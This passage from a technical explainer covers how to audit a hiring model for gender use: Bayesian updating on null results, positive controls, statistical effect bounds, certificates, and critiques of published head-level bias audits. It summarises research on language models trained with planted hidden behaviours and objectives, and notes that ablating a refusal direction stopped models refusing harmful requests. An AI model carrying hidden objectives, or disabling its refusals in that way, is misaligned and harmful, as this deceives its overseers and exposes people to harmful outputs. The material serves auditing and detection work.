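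Such leads can be wrong, because a large weight may be interference. They can also be incomplete, because weights between features don't account for competition in the softmax. An auditor therefore has to check each lead with a swap, and finding no leads doesn't show that the null result from the swaps also holds for applications the auditor hasn't tested.

Internal tests can also show where a null result from swaps might not hold. In the invented case with the mixed runs, two effects of 0.5 happened to cancel, so the auditor could swap gender in applications where one effect is likely to be weaker, such as those whose letters contain a single pronoun.

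## How much a null result proves

Suppose the auditor has analysed the hiring model and found no use of gender. How much this null result should lower suspicion depends on how often the same analysis detects gender in models that do use it. If it almost never does, it would probably have found nothing whether or not this model uses gender, so the null result is very weak evidence that the model does not.

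### Updating on a null

A method's detection rate d is the share of gender-using models in which it finds gender. Its false-alarm rate f is the share of models that don't use gender in which it reports gender anyway. Suppose 500 of 1,000 hiring models use gender, and f is 5%. The method gives a null result for 475 of the 500 models that don't use gender. If d is 60%, it also gives a null result for 200 of the 500 that do, so 200 of the 675 models with null results, or about 30%, use gender. If d is 95%, the method misses only 25 gender-using models, and the share falls to 25 of 500, or 5%.

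In general, if π is the probability of use before the analysis,

P(use | null) = π (1 − d) / [π (1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With f at 5%, a null leaves these probabilities that the model uses gender:

| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 9% | 46% | 88% |
| 60% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |

In the top row, the method reports gender equally often whether or not the model uses it, so a null result doesn't change the probability that the model uses gender. The right-hand column might apply to a model that the company trained on its own past decisions, if those decisions favoured men. In that column, even after a null result from a very good method, there is still about a one in three chance that the model uses gender.

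The false-alarm rate matters much less for a null result. Raising it from 5% to 20% only moves the 30% figure to 33%. But raising the threshold for what counts as a gender effect to reduce false alarms also lowers the detection rate, which weakens every null result. For input swaps, an auditor can use harmless rewordings to set the threshold, and *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases for this. The same paper cites work in which probes, sparse dictionaries and circuit searches produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Internal methods therefore also need a baseline, such as models that the auditor knows don't use gender.

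Two null results are stronger evidence than one only if the methods fail on different models. If two methods each detect use 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a null result from both leaves a 15% chance that the model uses the feature. If the second method misses exactly the same models as the first and raises the same false alarms, the chance stays at the 30% that one null result leaves. Two dictionaries trained on the same kind of text may be closer to the second case.

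### Measuring detection on known cases

To estimate the detection rate d, the auditor needs positive controls, which are models known to use the feature. The auditor can, for example, train copies of the hiring model on decisions that penalise women, mix them with copies that carry no penalty, and give the set to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. The share of penalising copies that the analyst identifies is an estimate of d.

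Establishing a high detection rate d takes many controls. If the analyst identifies all 20 controls, the 95% lower limit on d is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. If the analyst identifies 18 of them, the limit is 72%. Claiming a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 controls with no misses. After 20 successes out of 20, a cautious auditor would use the 86% figure. If the auditor started with a 50% probability that the model uses the feature, a null result would lower it to about 13%.

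Each control also has to use the feature, and training does not ensure that it does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a set of models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models with criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the original Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If an auditor used all 13 as controls and a method found exactly those seven, its detection rate would appear to be 54%, although it had found every model that clearly showed its behaviour. In the hiring case, the auditor can check each control by swapping gender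 in applications and confirming that the margin changes.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on their main set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An investigator agent, itself a language model, questioned each version using one tool and then gave ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse dictionaries gave little benefit on any group of models. These figures measure success at naming an unknown behaviour, whereas an auditor who tests for gender already knows what to look for.

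Knowing which signal to look for can make a large difference. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation on models that verifiably relied on a planted signal. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also pointed to signals in models that did not rely on them. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals. An auditor of the hiring model knows to look for "She" and "Ms", but may not know every detail from which the model could infer gender. A detection rate measured on stated gender should therefore not be used as the rate for inferred gender.

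### Why controls may be easier than the real case

Planting a behaviour can leave traces that a naturally learned behaviour would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics, including false facts about baking cakes. The researchers took the first five tokens of unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between each trained model's internal vectors and those of the original model. These averages revealed the topic of the training. An agent that could see them was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect that overfitting causes these traces, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

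Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. It led to the right habit 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly. They then trained new models from a different family on the first models' outputs. These students showed the habit about as often as their teachers, but the oracle led to the right habit only 16.3% of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the prior probability that a model has the habit were 50%, a null result would lower that probability to 38% at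 the first detection rate and 47% at the second.

One of the seven methods built the habit into the model's ordinary preference training, where developers teach a model which of two answers is better. This is closer to how a hiring model might pick up a preference for men. Scores for the oracle and for steering were usually among the lowest with this method. Mixing in unrelated data did not make habits harder to find as reliably as the 2025 results suggested. In eight comparisons using the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a method on models made in many different ways and not treating any single result as meaningful on its own. Their own evidence comes from small models with harmless habits.

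The best results in their study generally required comparing the trained model with a version from before the training. An auditor can make this comparison for every control, but probably has no version of the real hiring model that is known to ignore gender. A detection rate that depends on the comparison therefore doesn't carry over from the controls to the hiring model.

Controls may also use the feature more strongly than the audited model does. Suppose the auditor makes three groups of controls that lower women's margins by 1, 0.3 and 0.1 logits, and the method detects 95%, 60% and 15% of them. A null result is then good evidence against a penalty of 1 logit but very weak evidence against a penalty of 0.1. Controls may also use the feature through a different route than the audited model does. Suppose a decomposition of attention scores detects 95% of the controls in which gender changes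 where heads attend, but none of those in which heads only copy gender through W_OV. If the auditor considers both routes equally likely, the overall detection rate is 47.5%, and a null result lowers the probability that the model uses gender from 50% to only 36%.

### Bounding the size of the effect

For input swaps, the auditor can calculate a detection rate without controls. If swapping gender changes the decision in a share p of applications, the chance that n independent swaps show no change at all is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean sample is the 95% upper limit:

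p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 swaps and no changed decision, p_max is about 0.1%. This is an effect bound, since it limits how often gender can change the decision. If the company receives 200,000 applications a year, the bound still allows up to 200 changed decisions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval to harmful outputs. If no sampled output is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero, but its upper limit still depends on the number of samples.

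The swaps have to be independent. An auditor who writes 100 letters and tries 30 pairs of names in each has 3,000 swaps. But if every pair gives the same result within a letter, this amounts to 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

The bound also covers only applications drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose that the model penalises women only in applications for a post that receives one application in 1,000, and that the penalty always changes the decision. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain about three for this post, but it has a 5% chance of containing none, and then every swap would be clean. If the sample came only from applications in English, the 0.1% limit would not cover applications in French, however many swaps the auditor ran. The auditor has to sample a rare group separately to protect it, and 300 clean swaps within the group give a limit of 1%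 for it.

A bound on how often the decision changes misses smaller shifts in the margin. To include them, the auditor can record the absolute change in the probability of Yes for each swap, which is between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the true average change: the sample average plus √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of swaps. If the average change over 3,000 swaps is 0.004, the limit is 0.026. Most of that is the added term, which allows for the changes being as spread out as possible, even if nearly all of them are tiny.

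These formulas assume that the auditor fixed the number of swaps in advance. If the auditor checks the average after every hundred swaps and stops at the first good result, the limit is wrong more often than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the auditor checks. They also allow adaptive sampling, so an auditor who suspects engineering posts could test more of them and weight each result less in the average. Versions that adapt to the measured spread needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than versions based on Hoeffding's inequality. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support, and the results depended on how the experimenter chose the interventions.

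### The minimum cost of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a general theory of what a finite number of experiments can establish about a system's internals. It defines a certificate as a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim. A certificate has level α if the probability of asserting the claim when it is false is at most α, whichever mechanism makes it false.

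The cost depends on how closely a mechanism that falsifies the claim could imitate the real one. Let θ be the system's actual mechanism and θ′ a mechanism for which the claim is false. The experimenter can run several types of trial and devotes a share w_a of them to type a, whose outcomes follow the distribution P_θ^a. The information distance is

D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

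KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one trial favours the true mechanism over the false one, on a logarithmic scale. The infimum picks out the false mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the truth, including any that false mechanisms approach as a limit. The maximum picks the most informative mix of trials. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

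log(1/α) / D*

trials, with natural logarithms. They also give an adaptive procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as α becomes very small, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

Suppose the claim about the hiring model is that gender changes fewer than 0.1% of decisions, with α at 5%. If the true rate is zero, the hardest false case to rule out is a rate of exactly 0.1%. One clean swap has probability 1 under the true rate and 0.999 under the false one, so D* = ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001. The minimum is ln 20 / 0.001, again about 3,000 swaps. If the true rate is 0.05%, the claim still holds, but D* falls to 0.00015 and the minimum rises to about 19,500. The claim requires more swaps the closer the true rate is to the limit, so an auditor who can run only a few thousand should choose a limit well above the rate that seems likely.

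The information distance also depends on which parts of the system the experimenter can set or record. In two small networks that He and colleagues constructed, the outputs follow exactly the same distribution for every input at the delay they tested. The units feed back into one another in one network and form a chain in the other. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never distinguish the two, because D* is zero. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials. Likewise, if two routes in the hiring model carried gender to the margin and cancelled exactly on every application, no swap of the input could reveal them.

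### Why sampling cannot certify exactly zero

The definition of information distance shows why an auditor can certify that an effect is below a stated size but not that it is exactly zero. Let p again be the share of decisions that gender changes. The claim "p is below 0.1%" is false only for rates of 0.1% or more, all of which are some distance from zero. The claim "p is zero" is false for every positive rate, including rates arbitrarily close to zero. The infimum that defines D* is therefore 0. By He and colleagues' theorem, a certificate of level α then asserts the claim with probability at most α even when the claim is true, whatever the sample size.

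We can also see this without the theorem. Suppose an auditor declares the effect exactly zero after a million clean swaps. If the true rate is one in 100 million, all million swaps will be clean about 99% of the time, and the auditor will wrongly declare the effect zero. Requiring a billion clean swaps leads to the same error if the true rate is one in 100 billion.

The argument assumes that very small rates are possible. If the auditor had independent reason to believe the rate was either zero or at least 1%, about 300 clean swaps would be enough to reject the second option. The argument also doesn't apply to short forms, where the auditor can test every version instead of sampling. The auditor can also establish an exact zero from the weights, as with the small head whose key matrix mapped gender to zero.

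### When some heads suffice and when no smaller set does

He and colleagues tested their theory on claims about attention heads in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were to choose the right name in a sentence, recall a country's capital and answer multiple-choice questions. For each trial, they took two prompts with different correct answers, ran the model on one, and replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the final position with those heads' outputs from the other prompt. The trial succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. A set of heads suffices at a threshold of 0.9 if more than 90% of trials succeed.

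Before each audit, the researchers registered their claims and predicted how many trials each would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. At a level of 5%, an average of 11 of the 220 certificates would be false in the worst case, but every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample.

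These claims all have the form "some set of at most k heads suffices", so one working set proves such a claim. Proving that no smaller set suffices takes far more trials because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, certifying that three heads suffice for recalling capitals took 100 trials. Ruling out all 336 single heads took 800, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148. The researchers tested 118 claims that no smaller set suffices and certified all of them. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of result together gave the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

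The pairs needed only about two trials each because most of them fail almost every time. A pair that succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row with a probability of only 1%. The experimenter doesn't need to correct for the number of pairs, because the overall claim can be false only if some particular pair suffices and the experimenter wrongly rejected that pair.

Certifying a set of heads takes many more trials when its success rate is close to the threshold, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time on the name task, and certifying them against a threshold of 90% took a median of about 94,000 trials. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time and needed 391 trials. Reading the success rate off a sample is riskier. When a claim was false by half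 a percentage point, this shortcut accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Neither form of claim establishes whether the model uses a feature or a head. In GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeded in 7.2% of trials and the best pair in 46.6%, so no head or pair sufficed at the 0.9 threshold. Adding one more head produced a set that did, so the failure of the smaller sets doesn't show that the model uses none of those heads. In the hiring model, "no pair of heads suffices to carry gender to the decision" could be true even if 40 heads each carried a little of it. Finding a small sufficient set doesn't show that the remaining heads are unused either. If heads A and B can each carry gender alone, a certificate that A suffices doesn't establish what B does.

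An absence claim about heads requires many trials and has a stricter threshold. To show that no single head's gender information changes more than 1% of decisions, an auditor needs about 300 clean trials per head, or about 43,000 for a model with 144 heads, like GPT-2 small. Doing the same for every pair of heads takes about 3 million, because ruling out a pair takes about 300 clean trials at a 1% threshold, compared with two at a 90% threshold.

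Showing that a model does depend on something can take much less work. In five of the models, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 trials to certify that a direction in the residual stream controls refusals, meaning that more than 90% of the time, removing it stops the model from refusing. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65–91% before.

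### Proofs from the weights

A proof from the weights covers every input in a stated set, so it needs no confidence level and cannot miss a rare case in that set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced such proofs for small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has 8,320 parameters, with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The 151 models they trained averaged 99.92% accuracy.

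The simplest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about the mechanism. The head attends far more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They therefore treated the attention scores, the copying and the direct path separately, and assumed that any part they couldn't explain did as much damage as possible. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation. Because the explanation did not match the models exactly, they also guaranteed less:

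| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the three parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Short proofs that used only singular value decomposition to handle the unexplained remainder did much worse, and two of them guaranteed only about 0.0003% accuracy.

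Part of this work closely resembles a claim that an attention head does not use a feature. Gross and colleagues split the attention scores into one part that depends on which numbers are present and another that depends on their positions. Increasing a number by 1 raised its score by about 1.24, while the position terms averaged only 0.31. Setting the position terms to zero left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%, so the models seemed to make no important use of position. However, their proofs allowed for the worst possible order of the numbers and did not rely on this experiment.

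The same reasoning would work for gender in one head. If gender can change each attention score by at most ε, it can change each attention weight by at most a factor of e^(2ε), since it could raise one score and lower all the others. For ε = 0.05, the factor is about 1.11. This bound holds for every application where the limit ε holds, including those the auditor would never have sampled.

Such a limit is hard to carry through many layers. Unless we can account for how small errors combine, we have to assume in a proof that they always reinforce one another. If each later layer could at worst double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to 4.1 logits after 12 layers, which is useless as a bound on the margin even if the actual effect is tiny. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to scaling the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) groups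 their work with later studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It treats such proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

The largest model in He and colleagues' sampled audits has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the models in the 2024 proofs. Sampling works at this scale because it requires only the outcome of each trial, not an account of every component that produced it. For a hiring model with several billion parameters, an auditor might therefore be able to prove from the weights that a particular head is unaffected by a given gender direction, but would need sampled swaps to put an upper limit on gender's effect on the decision.

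## What published audits of model internals rule out, and how to report a null

Researchers who audit a model's internals usually want to find the components responsible for a bias or an error. Their claims that a component plays no part are often by-products of that search, and the evidence for them can be much weaker than the wording suggests.

### Heads described as dormant

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, present a method called DiffHeads. They asked models to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it refused to generalise. Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.9% of the questions unfairly when told to answer directly, and 22.1% when told to think step by step. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to a small cluster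 of bias heads that "stay largely dormant" under step-by-step prompting. A company that uses a model in hiring might take this to mean that the model's bias heads switch off if it reasons before it answers.

The evidence for dormancy is a score for each head:

S_h = (1/|R|) Σ_r [(W_O z_r) · v]₊²

R is the set of tokens in the answer, z_r is the head's value vector at token r, and v is a reference direction taken from the first few tokens of the answer. The brackets with the plus sign turn negative numbers into zero. A head that writes 3 units along v scores 9, while a head that writes −3 units along v, or 10 units at right angles to it, scores 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean a head is inactive. The score also contains no query-key terms, so it isn't evidence for or against the single-head claim or the all-heads claim, which are both about attention scores.

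Han and colleagues' own masking tests are evidence against dormancy. They zeroed heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B that ranked high on unfair answers but not on fair ones. This changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points under direct answering and up to 60 points under step-by-step prompting. If the heads were dormant under step-by-step prompting, the effect there should have been smaller. In the main test, masking the selected heads lowered Llama's step-by-step unfairness from 22.1% to 14.0%, while masking random heads lowered it only to 21.6%, so the selected heads must have been contributing something. The study is therefore evidence that certain heads affect unfair answers, and it supports none of the four absence claims.

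Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the study on compressed versions of the same two models, with fewer questions. The difference in behaviour replicated, with Qwen's unfairness rate at 80.0% for direct answers and 22.5% for step-by-step prompting. The account of the heads did not replicate, because none of the head sets Alam tested lowered the unfairness rate when ablated. Ablating one set of ten heads in Qwen changed only two answers on 80 questions, one in each direction.

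Several precautions make this null result more informative than most. As a positive control, Alam ablated the heads that scored high only on fair answers, which reliably destroyed the model's refusals, so the procedure could detect at least one real effect. Alam also compared the selected heads with ten random sets from the same layers. Unfairness rates after the random ablations ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so a single random set would have been a poor baseline. Before each run, Alam checked that the masking had changed the model's output. In an early run, the masking code had silently detached from the model, producing an apparent null.

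Alam also counted unclassifiable answers separately. Ablating one set of heads in Llama seemed to lower unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of the output was unclassifiable, so Alam attributed the result to damage to the model and excluded it. Because a damaged model can look unbiased, an auditor of the hiring model should likewise count answers that are neither Yes nor No separately.

Even with these precautions, the null result doesn't rule out a small effect. If the 80 questions are independent, two changed answers give a 95% upper limit of about 8% on the share of answers that this set of heads affects. The compression and the smaller question set may explain part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues, who found that masking the attention heads they chose also lowered unfairness on a benchmark where refusing to answer doesn't help.

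Alam's more serious objection is that the head score may reflect the prompt rather than bias. The scores' pattern across Qwen's heads correlated at −0.95 with a pattern computed from response length alone, which suggested that the heads tracked length. To test this, Alam asked the same questions with prompts that requested long or short answers. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the score among the short answers, while the choice of prompt explained 64% across all the answers. A drop in the score after the auditor switches to a step-by-step prompt is therefore not necessarily evidence of less bias.

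In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) claims less for a similar repair. The method removes four directions from the outputs of 20 heads. In BERT, this lowered the average gap between the model's confidence in "he" and "she" from 46.0 to 19.1 points. On a second benchmark, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, BERT's score worsened slightly, from 54.75 to 55.75. Jahan writes that the method provides "not a causal explanation or a complete fairness assessment", and that users should still check the model's outputs in their intended setting.

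### Nulls from removing a few components

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) audited CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. They used it to assign one of 42 occupations to each of 25,416 photographs. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses.

CLIP's representation of an image is a sum of the outputs of its attention heads and MLPs. Yasser and colleagues compared each head's average output for an occupation with the directions for texts such as "Woman" or "Older person", and selected the heads that specifically matched these texts. They then replaced each selected head's output with its average over all the images, which removes the head's information about any particular image. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to the group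 and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

| Heads replaced | V before | V after | V after replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads selected for gender | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Three heads selected for age | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.226 |

The random control varied by only about 0.002 over ten runs, so the gender effect is probably real, but it removes only 5% of the measured bias. The effect is much larger for some occupations. The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell to 55.3%, mostly because of a single head in the last layer.

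The age result is close to a null, and the paper interprets it in two ways. In its analysis of security guards, whom CLIP recognised 89.3% of the time if they were young and 44.8% if they were older, the paper says the result "confirms that age bias encoding is highly diffuse". Its later discussion leaves open whether age bias is spread over many heads or the selection method works badly for age. The later, more cautious reading is right, because the audit covered only the last four of CLIP's 24 layers, and replacing the three age heads lowered the gender measure by 0.015, far more than it lowered the age measure. One of the three was the last-layer head that dominated the gender result, so the method had not isolated heads specific to age.

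The gender result is a rough positive control for the age result, but only for effects concentrated in a few heads, since it doesn't show that the method would find a bias spread thinly over fifty. The age result therefore supports only a small part of a route claim, namely that what these three heads write about individual images accounts for little of the age disparity on this benchmark. It provides no evidence about attention scores, because the method measures only what heads write. The decision claim is false for age in any case, because seven occupations showed significant age disparities.

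Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, removed an even smaller part of a model. They tested GPT-2 small on the name task, using 300 sentences in which one person gives another an object, such as a drink or a book. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. A dictionary feature in layer 8, labelled as responding to cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as strong on failures as on successes. This suggested that the word made the model represent encryption, which then disrupted its choice of name.

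To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every position and ran the 45 sentences again. The number of correct answers fell from three to two. They conclude that the null result "rules out the simplest causal story" but leaves open a cause that involves several features, lies in an earlier layer, or requires an edit at particular positions.

Their other results make the first of these possibilities plausible. Nine other features separated failures from successes almost as well, and when the researchers repeated the analysis on five random sets of sentences, the cryptographic feature ranked first in only one. If several features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, as with two attention heads that can perform the same function. The researchers also scored only the name the model produced, so they would have missed a shift in the logits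 too small to change that name.

The paper's summary calls the feature "not a sufficient cause", but removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the failure. To test sufficiency, the researchers would have to add the feature to sentences about other objects, such as a drink, and see whether the model starts to fail.

In the hiring case, the same experiment would support the claim that the decisions don't depend on one particular gender feature in layer 8 while the rest of the model is intact. A route claim would be much stronger, because it would also have to cover other directions, layers and positions.

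### Reporting the unexplained part separately

An audit that lists only labelled features can hide how much of each vector they leave unexplained. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, report the unexplained part separately. They train one sparse dictionary, the atlas, on four language models together and label its features once. To audit a fifth model, they fit a linear map from the atlas features to that model's residual stream, then train a second dictionary on what the atlas did not reconstruct. The audit lists findings from the atlas in one channel and findings from the second dictionary in another, called the residual channel.

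At the one layer examined, the atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral 7B and 73% in Qwen2.5-7B. If an auditor of Qwen found no sign of gender among the atlas features, that finding would cover only the 27% of the variance that the atlas explains. The auditor can use the residual channel to search part of the rest.

To check the residual channel against known cases, Wu and Che trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They then ranked the features by how much stronger they were on transcripts that showed the objective. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six sets of runs. On Mistral, a dictionary trained on that model alone placed its best matching feature 12th on average. These controls are strong for planted behaviours, but Wu and Che acknowledge that they did not test a naturally arising objective.

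In one of their experiments, suppressing six directions from the residual channel while the model wrote its answer reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. Applying the edit only to the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. An auditor who tried only the prompt might have wrongly concluded that the directions had nothing to do with the behaviour. A report of a null result should therefore state the positions and the stage of the run at which the auditor made each edit.

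The residual channel can also miss features because, as Wu and Che point out, anything common to all the reference models counts as normal. If all four had learned from similar web text to rate women's applications lower, the atlas could already contain the relevant features, and a hiring model that did the same would not stand out. An empty residual channel would suggest that the model does nothing unusual compared with these four, which is not one of the four absence claims.

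Developers also report on internals in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's capabilities and risks. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose methods include emotion directions, sparse dictionary features and tools that describe internal vectors in words. Peiris notes that the card does not report results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. When a report omits a method for an episode, readers can't tell whether the developer applied it and found nothing or never applied it.

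A limited search found no audit or system card from 2025 or 2026 that uses a decomposition of attention to claim that something is absent from a model's computation, though one may exist. The nearest example is the preliminary finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku checks the stated colour of a banana without first working out the real one. That finding concerns a missing step in a calculation rather than an unused input feature, so its wording can't be directly reused for a claim about gender.

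### A specimen report for the hiring model

Wu and Che's template for reporting a finding covers the claim, the features and behaviour that support it, the effects of interventions, and the scope, including unresolved caveats. The example below adds a detection rate and an effect bound, which a null result also needs. All the figures are invented, and the model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

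| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Whether the applicant is a woman or a man, as stated by pronouns, titles and first names. The swaps leave hobbies, schools and career breaks unchanged. |
| Inputs | Applications in English of up to two pages, drawn at random from those received between January and June 2026. Of the 3,150 drawn, 150 had no clean gender swap, and the auditor excluded them. |
| Heads and routes | The attention scores of all 1,024 heads from the final position to every earlier position, in 200 pairs of swapped applications. The auditor did not decompose scores from other positions, what heads copy, or the MLP layers. |
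| Gender terms | In 986 heads, the gender-related terms changed no score by more than 0.05 in total between the two versions of an application. |
| Unexplained share | Terms containing a dictionary error made up 22% of the total size of all terms in the median head. In the other 38 heads they made up more than half, and the audit draws no conclusion about those heads. |
| Edits | Reversing the measured gender direction in the queries of all heads, and then separately in their keys, moved the margin by at most 0.06 logits. The edits covered every position. In copies trained to penalise women through attention, the same edits moved it by at least 0.2. |
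| Positive controls | An analyst examined the attention scores of 60 copies of the model without knowing which ones penalised women. The analyst identified 18 of 20 copies with a penalty of about 1 logit and 9 of 20 with a penalty of about 0.3, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 with no penalty. Gender swaps had confirmed the penalties. |
| Effect bound | No decision changed in 3,000 swaps, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1%. The probability of Yes changed by 0.004 on average, with a 95% upper limit of 0.026. |
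| Conclusion | For applications like those tested, stated gender changes at most 0.1% of decisions, with 95% confidence. The attention analysis found no sizeable gender term in 986 heads. The audit does not establish that the model ignores inferred gender or that no route carries gender. |

The entry for the feature matters because a model can penalise women without responding to pronouns. Jahan recounts that Amazon withdrew an internal résumé-screening system after engineers found that it ranked applicants lower if their résumés mentioned women's colleges or the word "women's". An audit that swapped only pronouns, titles and first names could have missed this, so the auditor of the hiring model would need to swap details like these too.

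The 150 excluded applications also limit the conclusion, because gender may matter most in them. If gender decided the outcome in all 150, it would decide almost 5% of the sample, even though the tested applications gave an upper bound of 0.1%.

The positive controls show that the attention analysis contributes little on its own. It detects a penalty of 1 logit 90% of the time and a penalty of 0.3 logits 45% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the probability that the model has such a penalty starts at 50%, a null result lowers it to about 10% for the larger penalty and only 37% for the smaller one. With just 20 controls of each kind, the true detection rates could be as low as 72% and 26%, in which case a null result would lower the probability only to 23% and 44%. These figures also assume that the real model would use gender much as the trained copies do.

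The 0.1% limit on changed decisions therefore comes entirely from the swaps. To follow up on the attention analysis, the auditor could use another dictionary to examine the 38 heads with large error terms, and look for kinds of application in which those heads respond differently to women and men.

A company that received this report might want to put a single sentence on its recruitment page. An overclaiming sentence and a corrected version could be:

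| Overclaiming | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "An analysis of the model's attention heads shows that it does not use gender when it screens applicants." | "In 3,000 applications in English, switching the applicant's stated gender never changed the model's answer, so we estimate with 95% confidence that it changes no more than 1 in 1,000 decisions on similar applications." |

The first sentence uses attention scores to support a claim about decisions. Even if the gender terms were exactly zero in all 1,024 heads, gender could still affect decisions through what the heads copy. The corrected sentence leaves out attention because the evidence about decisions comes from the swaps. It also specifies stated gender, so an applicant who attended a women's college can see that the test did not cover that part of her CV.
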